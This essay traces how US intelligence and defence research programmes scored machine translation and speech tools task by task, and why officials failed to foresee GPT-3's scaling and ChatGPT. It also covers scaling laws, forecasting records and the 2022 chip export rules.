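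Translation researchers needed a score that a computer could calculate overnight. In 2002, IBM researchers partly funded by DARPA introduced one called BLEU. It compares the machine's output with a human translation using the formula BLEU = B × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^¼. Here p₁ is the share of the machine's words that also appear in the human translation, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. B is 1, or less if the output is too short. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. BLEU gives no credit for a correct synonym that the human translation doesn't use, and Olive warned that it was insensitive to whether a reader could understand the output.

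Olive's programme, GALE, which began in 2005, used people to measure the accuracy of machine translation. An editor changed the machine's translation until it had the same meaning as a human one, and accuracy was 1 minus the ratio of edits to words. In Olive's example, a machine translated the name of the Iraqi city of Baquba as "the city of penalty", and its 33 words needed 11 edits in all, an accuracy of 67 per cent. In 2006 GALE's starting point was 55 per cent for text and 35 per cent for speech. Olive's target was 95 per cent in five years, together with an engine that would answer analysts' questions better than people could.

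The systems were useful long before they were accurate. Before May 2004, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had two people reading English sources. A year later it had ten, and the machines were processing 5,000 Arabic documents a week, 300 of which went on to human translators. AFCEA, an association for military communications, describes a sister programme, MADCAT, for reading handwriting and other documents. It started by reading 40 per cent of characters correctly, which meant less than 5 per cent of words, and aimed for 90 per cent accuracy.

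IARPA took on the languages that commercial companies neglected. Its *Babel* programme aimed to build a transcription system for any new language within one week, good enough for keyword search. Contractors got 40 to 80 hours of transcribed telephone speech in each language. Scorers calculated 1 − mean(P_miss + β × P_FA) over all the keywords, where P_miss is the share of a keyword's occurrences that the system missed, P_FA is its false-alarm rate, and β is a weight that IARPA fixed in advance. A perfect system scores 1 and a system that returns nothing scores 0. Harper, who managed the programme, set the target at about 0.3 because earlier systems had reached that level in Cantonese and Mandarin.

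IARPA's *Babel Overview* (2011) also provided for a test in a "surprise language" that contractors learned about only at the end of each phase. Fiscus and Chen's *Overview of the NIST Open Keyword Search 2013 Evaluation Workshop* reports that the first, in 2013, was Vietnamese and that teams had four weeks to build a system. By 2016 NIST had cut the time to one week. These tests prepared contractors only for uncertainty about which language would matter next.

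Babel's successor, MATERIAL, came closest to what people later did with chatbots. IARPA's *Machine Translation for English Retrieval of Information in Any Language (MATERIAL)* describes a system in which an analyst types a question in English and the machine searches speech and text in a language such as Somali, Pashto or Kazakh, then returns short English summaries. Contractors built it as a chain of speech recogniser, translator, search engine and summariser. NIST's *Option Period 2 Evaluation Plan* (2021), dated a year after GPT-3, still had teams submit translations from text and from speech as separate exercises.

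### How mission framing works

The structure of these programmes was enough to narrow officials' view of progress, even if no official was narrow-minded. An agency that collects foreign speech and text needs transcription, translation and search, so it writes a separate contract for each, with a score to measure progress. The contractor hires people who can raise that score, and the agency hires people who can judge whether it has gone up. AI Magazine describes several decades of "siloed research" after DARPA's attempts at integrated systems failed in the 1980s. A new system goes to the office for the task it most resembles, which rejects it if it does not beat the current tool. No office checks whether the same system also comes close to the current tools for other offices' tasks.

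In *Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments*, Tushman and Anderson (1986) studied the histories of the cement, airline and minicomputer industries. They distinguished breakthroughs that build on what established firms know from those that make that knowledge worthless. Established firms tended to introduce the first kind and newcomers the second. Language models were a mixed case. They devalued years of work on Arabic word structure and pronunciation dictionaries, but skill with large text collections and statistical methods remained valuable.

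*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) fits the case better. It examines the industry that makes machines for aligning patterns on silicon wafers. Companies divide their engineers by component, and over time the engineers come to notice only the problems that the current design makes important. They miss innovations that keep familiar components but change how they fit together. Engineers at Kasper, a leading maker of these machines, examined a rival machine from Canon and pronounced it a copy of their own. They missed its improved mechanism for setting the gap between pattern and wafer, which had hardly mattered in the machines they knew.

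The language model was the equivalent of that mechanism. For decades, speech recognisers and statistical translators had used one to estimate which of several candidate word sequences was the most plausible English, so that "recognise speech" beat "wreck a nice beach". Olive's list of ways to reach 95 per cent includes "new methods for Language Modeling" as one item among many. GPT-3 was a language model made so large that it could do the whole job. The parallel is not exact, because GPT-3 also relied on a new kind of network, the transformer. But people who had worked with language models for twenty years had good reason to think of them as a component for ranking word sequences.

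### GPT-3's translation scores

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (May 2020). The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, and OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text. About 93 per cent of the words in its training data were English. To test it on translation, the researchers gave it 64 sentences with their translations, then a new sentence, and let it continue the text without changing its parameters. They compared its BLEU scores with those of the best systems they could find that had been trained on translated text.

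| Direction | Best specialised system | GPT-3 with 64 examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 45.6 | 32.6 | −13.0 |
| English to German | 41.2 | 29.7 | −11.5 |
| English to Romanian | 38.5 | 21.0 | −17.5 |
| French to English | 35.0 | 39.2 | +4.2 |
| German to English | 40.2 | 40.6 | +0.4 |
| Romanian to English | 39.9 | 39.5 | −0.4 |

GPT-3 was on average 14 points worse than specialised systems at translating out of English, but 1.4 points better at translating into English, the direction an American intelligence analyst needs. OpenAI's researchers doubted the French and German comparisons because few teams seemed to have competed on those tests into English. The Romanian comparison is more convincing, because GPT-3 came within half a point of the specialised system after seeing 64 labelled examples, while that system had trained on 608,000.

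An official in charge of translation could still reasonably have set the GPT-3 paper aside. The model was interesting, but it generally translated less well than the best existing systems. It did not process speech, and the paper tested its translation on French, German and Romanian, which were not the languages she was short of. With so little foreign text in its training data, it would have been poor at Pashto.

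The same model, GPT-3, was also tested unaltered on dozens of other tasks. It guessed the last word of a paragraph correctly 86.4 per cent of the time, against 68.0 for the previous best system. It answered 71.2 per cent of a set of trivia questions from memory, against 68.0 for a system that could search 21 million documents. It did badly on a reading test that requires counting and arithmetic, scoring 36.5 against 89.1, and on English examinations for Chinese secondary schools, scoring 46.8 against 90.0. Compared task by task, GPT-3 looks uneven, usually behind and occasionally ahead, but it was one model doing every task, and each rival was a system for a single task.

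The researchers had also trained smaller versions of the model, and comparing the different sizes gave the more important result. Translation scores rose steadily with size in all six directions, and trivia scores rose just as smoothly, though the gains on some tests of common sense were slight. Some academics had recently argued that adding ever more hardware and data was "not the path forward", because doubling a model's size had added only 1.5 points on the paragraph test. GPT-3 added 18. An official could use the rise in scores across many unrelated tasks, together with the scaling laws published that January, to help forecast how good the next system would be, whereas a single score measures only how good a system is today.

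### What the government's advisers expected

Official advice before 2020 pointed away from such a forecast. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the US government on technical questions, studied AI for the Pentagon's research office. Its careful 2017 report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, made several points that still hold up. JASON called the successes of neural networks since 2010 "broad and unforeseen" and recognised that leading research was becoming possible only for large organisations with big datasets and many chips. It advised the Pentagon to keep knowledgeable staff tracking the field and to give its researchers central access to computing. It also warned that neural networks were weak on reliability and that nobody could fully explain their behaviour.

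They were wrong about how general AI would become. They saw "no present signs" that the revolution in AI would lead to artificial general intelligence, the ability to do any intellectual task a person can, and advised the Pentagon to spend modestly on it. They expected neural networks to become one building block in hybrid systems and called them "not the only or final answer".

JASON's most important mistake concerned data. It found that, except in a few special cases, the performance of neural networks depended on large datasets in which people had labelled every example with the right answer. Labels are expensive, so this seemed to limit progress. But a paragraph on language processing in the same report explains how to train a network to predict each next word in a sentence. This needs no human labelling because the text already contains the right answers, and the internet has trillions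 of words of text. JASON left the method out of its findings.

JASON also came close to recognising how much computing power mattered. Its report cites a 1997 newspaper claim that a computer would need something like human intuition to beat a Go champion. In 2016 a computer did so with neural networks, search and fast hardware, without any breakthrough in general machine thinking. JASON concluded that winning at Go was no step towards general intelligence, but it could equally have concluded that computing power kept solving problems people thought required understanding. The report estimated that training a network took up to 10²¹ operations. Just over three years later, GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³, three hundred times as many.

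*A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (Technica Curiosa, 2017) presents the agency's account of AI in three waves, as described by John Launchbury, who ran its information office. The first wave consisted of rules that experts wrote by hand, as in tax software. The second was statistical learning, including neural networks. The third, still to come, would adapt to context, explain itself and learn from one or two examples. Launchbury judged second-wave systems "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable", which is still a fair description of chatbots that answer most questions well but sometimes invent facts. He also wrote that these systems had "minimal capability to reason", could not carry knowledge from one domain to another, and needed 50,000 examples or more where a child needs one or two. GPT-3 contradicted the claims about carrying knowledge between domains and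 needing many examples, and its successors have contradicted the claim about reasoning.

In September 2018 the agency based its spending on this account when it announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion to develop the third wave (DARPA, 2018). DARPA's director, Steven Walker, said that the training of existing machines "must cover every eventuality", which he thought impossible. He wanted machines that could communicate like humans and cope with new situations. The sum covered all the agency's AI investments over five years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*, so AI Next was a smaller bet than it sounds. Within about four years the public had machines that communicated in a human-like way, but they were larger versions of second-wave machines. DARPA was right that such systems would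 come without performance guarantees or dependable explanations of their answers.

The same assumptions appear elsewhere. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2019), which does research for the Pentagon, limited its study to "Narrow AI not General AI". Alspector and Dietterich wrote in June 2020, a month after the GPT-3 paper, that attempts to learn extended conversation from recorded conversations "have largely failed". They thought success would require a way to represent what each speaker believes about the other's beliefs. Their description of past attempts was accurate when they wrote it, as were most of the advisers' statements about existing systems. The error was to treat the limits of those systems as limits of the method. Mission framing cannot be the whole cause, because JASON's briefings came largely from universities, where many people believed the same.

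### The case for scoring by task

The people who ran these programmes could defend their approach well because it put tools into use, and an agency with a growing backlog of Arabic intercepts in 2004 could not wait for a general theory of language. In Afghanistan, American soldiers carried the Phraselator, which recognised a few thousand English phrases and played recorded translations. Wayne reported that units for monitoring foreign broadcasts sped up the work eight to ten times. Prabhakar counted more than 35 GALE systems in service around the world.

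Promises of general machine ability also had a poor record, and an official who dismissed every one made between 1956 and 2019 would seldom have been wrong. In the 1960s DARPA funded Shakey, a robot meant to combine perception, reasoning and action, then turned to separate problems when combining them proved too hard. It tried integrated systems again in the 1980s with a self-driving vehicle and an electronic assistant for pilots, and neither succeeded. By the end of that decade two-thirds of the largest American companies were reportedly using expert systems, programs built from specialists' rules, but the research soon stopped producing new results.

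This defence is much stronger for the years before 2020 than for the months after. Earlier enthusiasts had offered demonstrations and predictions, whereas OpenAI reported results on public tests and scored its translations with the formula that DARPA had helped fund. A sceptical official could have seen what had happened by comparing existing measures across tasks, but an office that exists to improve one task has no reason to do that.

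## 2020–2022: which warnings existed before ChatGPT, and who acted on them

The main warning was a formula that anyone could download. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020), published four months before GPT-3, described how a language model's errors shrink as its developer spends more. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI. They trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words and fragments of words), and measured each model's loss on text it had not seen.

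Loss is the prediction error that scaling laws describe. It is calculated by taking the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token in a test text, dropping the minus sign, and averaging the results. A model that was always certain of the right token would have a loss of 0.

### The compute law

Kaplan and colleagues found that, if the developer divides the budget well between model size and data, the loss L falls with training compute C as L = (C₀/C)^0.05, where C₀ is a constant. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a reduction of 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much.

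A small drop in loss greatly raises the probability a model gives to a whole passage. A model with a loss of 3 gives the right token a probability of about 5 per cent on (geometric) average, because e^−3 is about 0.05. If a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss to 2.67, that probability rises to about 7 per cent. These gains multiply over a hundred tokens, so the larger model gives the true passage a probability more than a hundred trillion times higher.

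The design of the model hardly mattered, since changing its proportions at a fixed size moved the loss by only a few per cent. The models also improved on other kinds of text roughly in line with their progress on the web pages they had trained on. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually but saw no sign of it. An official who read this in early 2020 could have concluded that the next advance would need money and chips more than a new idea. DARPA's AI Next was based on nearly the opposite premise.

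The law has held up well. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reviews the later measurements, and nearly all the simple power-law fits give an exponent near 0.05. It also recounts how OpenAI accurately predicted the final loss on a body of computer code for GPT-4, the successor it released in 2023. OpenAI fitted the curve to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

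GPT-3 was the first very expensive bet that language models would keep improving as they grew and trained on more text. A specialist could find reasons to dismiss its translation scores, but other readers quickly saw its broader significance. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports on a workshop whose participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from more parameters and more text. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

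In March 2021 *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), part of Stanford's yearly survey of the field, briefly described GPT-3 and its "surprising behavior". It included a chart showing that average accuracy across 42 tests rose as the model grew. No single language office had reason to make this comparison, but it was available in a free report that policymakers read.

### Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues had made an expensive mistake in advising that most of any increase in training compute go towards larger models. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on a lot. Under their advice, ten times the compute would go on a model about five times larger, trained on only about twice the text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*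 (2026), they had extrapolated from the early part of training runs, which biased them towards large models with short training.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published the correction in March 2022 in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Its researchers trained more than 400 models and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. The rule of thumb is 20 tokens for every parameter. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. By DeepMind's rule, OpenAI should have used the same compute to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens.

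DeepMind tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla was trained with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, and beat it on a wide range of tests. Chinchilla also beat GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion parameters.

Chinchilla made AI progress harder to track from outside. Parameter count, the easiest figure to collect, was no longer a good guide to ability, since Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size. Compute was still a good guide, but the same amount now produced a more capable model than the 2020 paper had implied, so anyone who had used that paper's advice to forecast 2022 would have predicted too little progress.

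### What the curve left out

In February 2022, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wrote *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, partly for policymakers. The paper stressed that, oddly, a developer can predict a model's loss but not which skills the model will have.

The clearest case of a sudden jump in ability is three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the full model 80 per cent. A chart of only the small models would have shown a flat line near zero, even though their loss fell smoothly as they got larger. Gopher's scores rose in a similar way on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per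 cent, and the largest scored 60.

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and arithmetic is a tiny part of it, so a model can suddenly get better at arithmetic without noticeably changing the average. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict on a given day than on average over a season. Some of the abruptness probably also comes from multiplying the success rates of individual steps. If a problem has ten steps and the model gets each step right 60 per cent of the time, it solves the whole problem less than 1 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent a step it solves 11 per cent of such problems, and at 95 per cent it solves 60 per cent. Steady progress on the steps therefore looks sudden to anyone who marks only the final answer.

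*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) describes a company that trains a larger model as "buying a mystery box", because the company cannot reliably predict which new capabilities the model will have. This limits what one can fairly expect of an intelligence agency.

The curve supported a warning that language models would get much better at many tasks within a few years, and that nobody could list the tasks in advance. It was not enough to predict that a chatbot able to write working programs would appear in November 2022. Officials tend to act on precise warnings, and the one the curve supported was closer to "Japan may attack somewhere."

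The uncertainty was a reason to try each model as it came out. Ganguli and colleagues point out that some of a model's abilities stay unknown after training until someone types in the right request. One of the co-authors, Jack Clark, had already proposed in 2021, with the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, that governments measure AI abilities themselves. From November 2021 people in most countries could sign up on OpenAI's website and use GPT-3 the same day.

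### How other experts did

The agencies published no forecasts that anyone can score. Other experts did, and their record shows that forecasting AI progress was hard even for people with no secrecy rules and no established mission to protect.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a contest in which professional forecasters competed for prize money by predicting the best scores on four AI tests. These included MMLU and MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems without multiple-choice options that his group had built. He reviewed the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*. The best MATH score was 6.9 per cent when the contest opened, and the forecasters expected it to reach 12.7 per cent by 30 June 2022. It reached 50.3 per cent. On MMLU they expected 57.1 per cent, and the best score was about 68. Progress was somewhat slower than forecast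 on only one test, which measured how well image recognition resists deliberate attempts to fool it.

The 50.3 per cent came from Google's Minerva, a model with extra training on mathematical text, which was announced on the day the forecasts were for. A day earlier the record was about 7 per cent, and the same forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. The contest is therefore weaker evidence of poor judgement than the gap between forecast and result suggests. But it is good evidence that AI scores on a test can barely change for a year and then rise sevenfold overnight.

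Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. They gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3 per cent by 2026, and Minerva reached that level four years early. Steinhardt believed that typical AI researchers would have done even worse. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

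*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from May and June 2022 of people who had recently published on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language. Only 17 per cent agreed that larger versions of existing techniques, with the data and compute that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Half thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some problems, and 30 per cent expected the field's funding and jobs to fall by at least half within ten years.

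The scaling question is strict enough that a person could answer no and still expect something like ChatGPT. The sample is also small, at 327 people or about 5 per cent of those eligible, and many respondents came through Twitter. The survey is still unusually useful because respondents also had to guess their colleagues' answers. They guessed that 47 per cent would agree about scaling, which was their largest error in the survey. An agency that put the question to its academic advisers would have heard mostly doubt, while one that followed the public argument would have thought the field evenly split. Counting opinions would have misled the agency either way, because a few teams inside companies had the best evidence.

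Surveys of AI researchers in general show the same surprise as it happened. Respondents estimate when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the surveys report the year by which the combined forecast gives a 50 per cent chance of this. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares three rounds of these surveys.

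| Year of survey | Year with a 50 per cent chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |

The forecast date moved by one year during the six years that included the scaling laws and GPT-3, then by thirteen years during the year that included ChatGPT. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a late 2019 survey by a different group that also gave 2060 for a similar milestone.

These dates depend heavily on how the question was asked. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had to name a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who had to give a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Even 34 years was sooner than the previous year's combined forecast. Estimates for 32 specific tasks moved much less, one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' expectations for the whole field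 more than for any one task.

An intelligence agency might have trusted superforecasters most. They are generalists with a proven record of predicting world events, and their name comes from forecasting tournaments that IARPA itself began to fund in 2011. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament on global risks with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI systems later achieved.

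| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups forecast too low on all four questions. General caution about technology does not explain this, because the same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule had an advantage because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities, but the result still reflects poorly on expert judgement.

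One forecaster in the tournament wrote in a comment on Steinhardt's later review, *AI forecasting two years in*, that they had skipped the MMLU question because they already knew GPT-4's score, many months before the public did. OpenAI employees and some outside testers could use the model before its release, so for a while in 2022 the people best able to forecast AI progress had signed agreements not to share what they knew.

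### Have forecasts improved?

Accurate forecasts of AI progress have come mostly from people who follow AI closely and look about a year ahead. By mid-2023 the record on the MATH benchmark was 69.6 per cent, well inside the range Steinhardt had published the previous summer. He concluded that AI experts can forecast well when they have to write down numbers with some money at stake, and that he had judged them too harshly based on hallway conversations. The superforecasters had been too cautious. In their first round, before they had fully taken in Minerva's result, they gave only a 5 per cent chance to a score above 55 per cent in 2024.

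Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which 421 people forecast AI test results. Many were early in their AI careers, and half expected machines to match people at everything by 2030.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
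| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The survey's largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, which is the NSA's own field. Some forecasters expected companies to play down their models' hacking skill to avoid scrutiny, and others had not extended the trend. Respondents also forecast combined annualised revenue of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but it reached $30.4 billion, so even believers in AI underestimated how fast customers would buy.

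In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to forecast a measure kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It tracks the longest software tasks, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes evaluations that were designed to last for years but that models saturate in months.

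Long-range forecasts have done worst. In the 2023 survey, a year after ChatGPT's release, AI researchers gave AI a 50 per cent chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by around 2050. That estimate was more than twenty years too late. OpenAI released a solution to one Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians announced the next day that it had passed several checkers (Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

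### The officials who read the trend

Some people in and around the US government drew the right conclusion in time. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice-chair. The other members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, Christopher Darby, who ran In-Q-Tel, and Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA.

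The commission's final report of March 2021 begins with a warning that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The commission treated computing power as a strategic resource. It wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, work with the Netherlands and Japan to limit exports of the machines that make them, and give American university researchers shared access to large computers.

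In 2019 Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Ben Buchanan argued there in 2020 that AI rests on algorithms, data and compute, and that governments should pay more attention to compute, partly because hardware is easier to control. The same year his colleague Saif Khan argued that only the most advanced chips make it affordable to train leading AI systems. By 2022 Buchanan, Khan, Matheny and another Georgetown colleague, Tarun Chhabra, had all taken posts in the Biden White House.

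On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". On 7 October the Commerce Department began to require licences to export advanced AI chips, and equipment for making advanced chips, to China. ChatGPT came out less than eight weeks later.

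The rule covered chips that passed two thresholds. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, measured as trillions of operations a second times the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100, the standard chip for training AI at the time, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which comes to 4,992. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. This threshold shows that the drafters had thought about how companies train very large models, because that speed matters most when thousands of chips work together on one model.

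The rule is good evidence that some officials believed compute would decide who led in AI, and acted on that belief despite considerable diplomatic damage, but it is weak evidence that they foresaw any particular product. The department justified the rule by China's use of advanced computing for weapons, military planning and surveillance, reasons that would have applied without any language model. Nothing suggests that the drafters expected ChatGPT. Nvidia soon began selling China a version of the A100 that fell outside the rule because its links were slowed to 400 gigabytes a second.

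### Why the agencies did not get the message

The public record is not enough to settle this, and some agency staff must have read the same papers. The most likely explanation is that the White House staff and the agencies had different questions to answer. The White House staff wanted to know how to keep something out of China's hands, and for that they needed only to believe that compute mattered. To prepare for ChatGPT, an agency would have had to ask what an American company was about to release and how it would affect the agency's own work. Foreign intelligence services do not usually study their own country's companies, so nobody in particular was responsible for asking. This fits Schelling's remark about contingencies that everyone leaves to somebody else.

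The commission judged that intelligence had more to gain from AI than any other national-security mission, and it urged the agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. But this was advice about adopting AI. An agency could follow it by buying better transcription and image search for the offices that already did those jobs, and one that thought in terms of its existing missions would have read the warning as a procurement plan.

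The understanding also depended on a few people, a weakness Cohen and Levinthal saw in gatekeepers. Matheny had left IARPA in 2018, and his group worked at a university and wrote unclassified papers. Darby's seat on the commission gave In-Q-Tel early notice, but In-Q-Tel's long-standing difficulty was at a later stage, with the CIA's own offices.

### How much of the surprise was general

On this evidence, most of the surprise was unavoidable. Nobody outside the companies could have named the month or the skills, and the companies could not fully predict the skills either. Professional forecasters with prize money at stake failed to predict a sevenfold jump, most language researchers doubted that scale would be enough, and AI researchers collectively moved their forecast dates by thirteen years after the fact. An NSA as open as a university would probably still have been surprised in November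 2022, since the universities were.

Perhaps three-quarters of the surprise was general and a quarter institutional, though these figures are a judgement, and facts the agencies keep secret could change them in either direction. The institutional quarter is the part that did not depend on a forecast. By the end of 2021 the scaling curve was nearly two years old, another part of the government was building a policy on compute, and anyone with a credit card could use GPT-3. An analyst could have given it a week of foreign newspapers, which are not secret, asked it to translate them, summarise them and answer questions about them, and repeated the test with each new model. If anyone in the agencies did this, the results did not reach the officials who later said they were surprised.

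## 2022–2024: what US intelligence agencies said after ChatGPT, and whether their reasons hold

Several of those officials spoke at the Intelligence and National Security Summit, an annual conference near Washington, on 13 and 14 July 2023. Federal News Network reported that they broadly agreed the previous nine months of AI progress had been surprising, though that was the reporter's word and the officials used milder ones. George Barnes, the NSA's deputy director, called the progress a "big acceleration" and said several agency heads and the congressional committees that oversee them were struggling to work out what to do about it.

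Barnes also announced that the NSA was writing a new AI "roadmap" for its own use. According to Janes, it would also cover how adversaries might use AI against the United States. At the previous year's conference, the moderator had asked each leader how their agency's focus had shifted since the last one, and Barnes talked about recruiting, according to the NSA's published account (2022). Ten months later he was talking about AI, though one panel answer doesn't show everything on a deputy director's mind.

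Jason Wang, technical director of one of the NSA's computer-science research groups, said the agency was exploring language models for writing first drafts and summarizing large collections. He cautioned that models cost so much to train that their knowledge would always be four to six months old, and that nobody fully understood how they behaved at scale. Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's director of AI innovation, said her agency was still experimenting and mentioned similar uses. Rachel Grunspan ran the AI initiative of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies. She said its 2019 strategy was "definitely due" for an update, but that she was glad nobody had updated it sooner because so much had changed.

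Gilbert Herrera became the NSA's research director in 2021, after almost forty years at Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering for American nuclear weapons. His job at the NSA included preventing this kind of surprise. In The Record's *The NSA's research chief on emerging tech* (May 2023), he said AI was developing much faster than he had ever expected. He had worked on AI for some time and "never thought it could actually help research".

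Early in his tenure, Herrera gave MIT Technology Review an interview, which Schneier's *Interview with the Head of the NSA's Research Directorate* summarised as a lot of talk about quantum computing, 5G networks and the problems of big data. Quantum computing may have taught him to distrust forecasts. He told MeriTalk about a 2004 workshop, organised by an intelligence research office, that produced a 268-page report with roadmaps for eight kinds of quantum computer. He said that if any one of the eight had met its 2012 goal, it would still have beaten the world's best machine some twelve years later. That experience gave him good reason to discount projections of steady improvement.

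In March 2024 Herrera gave his fullest explanation to WIRED. The interviewer recalled that the code agencies had once invented public-key cryptography in secret and asked whether the same had happened with language models. Herrera said the NSA could not have created them because it could not use Americans' data and did not have the money. He had heard that Microsoft was spending $10 billion a quarter on its computing platform; the whole US intelligence budget is about $100 billion a year. He also described AI as the latest stage in a long history of automating the agency's work.

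Herrera was answering a question about building a model, and the reasons he gave, data rules and money, are reasons for not building one. They don't explain the surprise, because an agency can foresee a model it could never afford to build. They bear on the last of the four questions set out earlier, whether the institution could act, while the surprise depends on the first three.

### "Three years before ChatGPT"

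*U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024), a news story, seems to contradict all of this. It describes Sable Spear, a 2019 operation in which the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, wanted to map the Chinese trade in illicit fentanyl. The agency hired Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley company, to collect and analyse unclassified data, mostly from the internet and the dark web. The operation found twice as many suspect companies as human analysts had found alone, and 400 per cent more people.

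Most of that is pattern-finding in records, which agencies had bought for years. The new part was the company's use of generative AI, software that produces text, to summarize the evidence for possible criminal cases. Brian Drake, who ran AI at the Defense Intelligence Agency and coordinated the project, said the work would have been impossible without AI.

The headline is true in the narrow sense that one contractor used a text generator for one step of one project. The story omits the model's size and how much editing its summaries needed, and the figures come from people with an interest in the project's success. Rhombus also says it predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80 per cent certainty. A single forecast like this is hard to grade, since a forecaster who gives many events an 80 per cent chance will be right about most and wrong about some.

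If the account is accurate, though, the surprise is harder to excuse, because part of the intelligence community had seen a machine write usable prose in 2019, the year OpenAI released GPT-2, and had treated it as part of its work on fentanyl.

### The rules on Americans' data

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, is the main authority for what US intelligence agencies may collect. It allows them to collect, keep or share information about "US persons" only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, companies incorporated in the United States and groups made up mostly of citizens and permanent residents.

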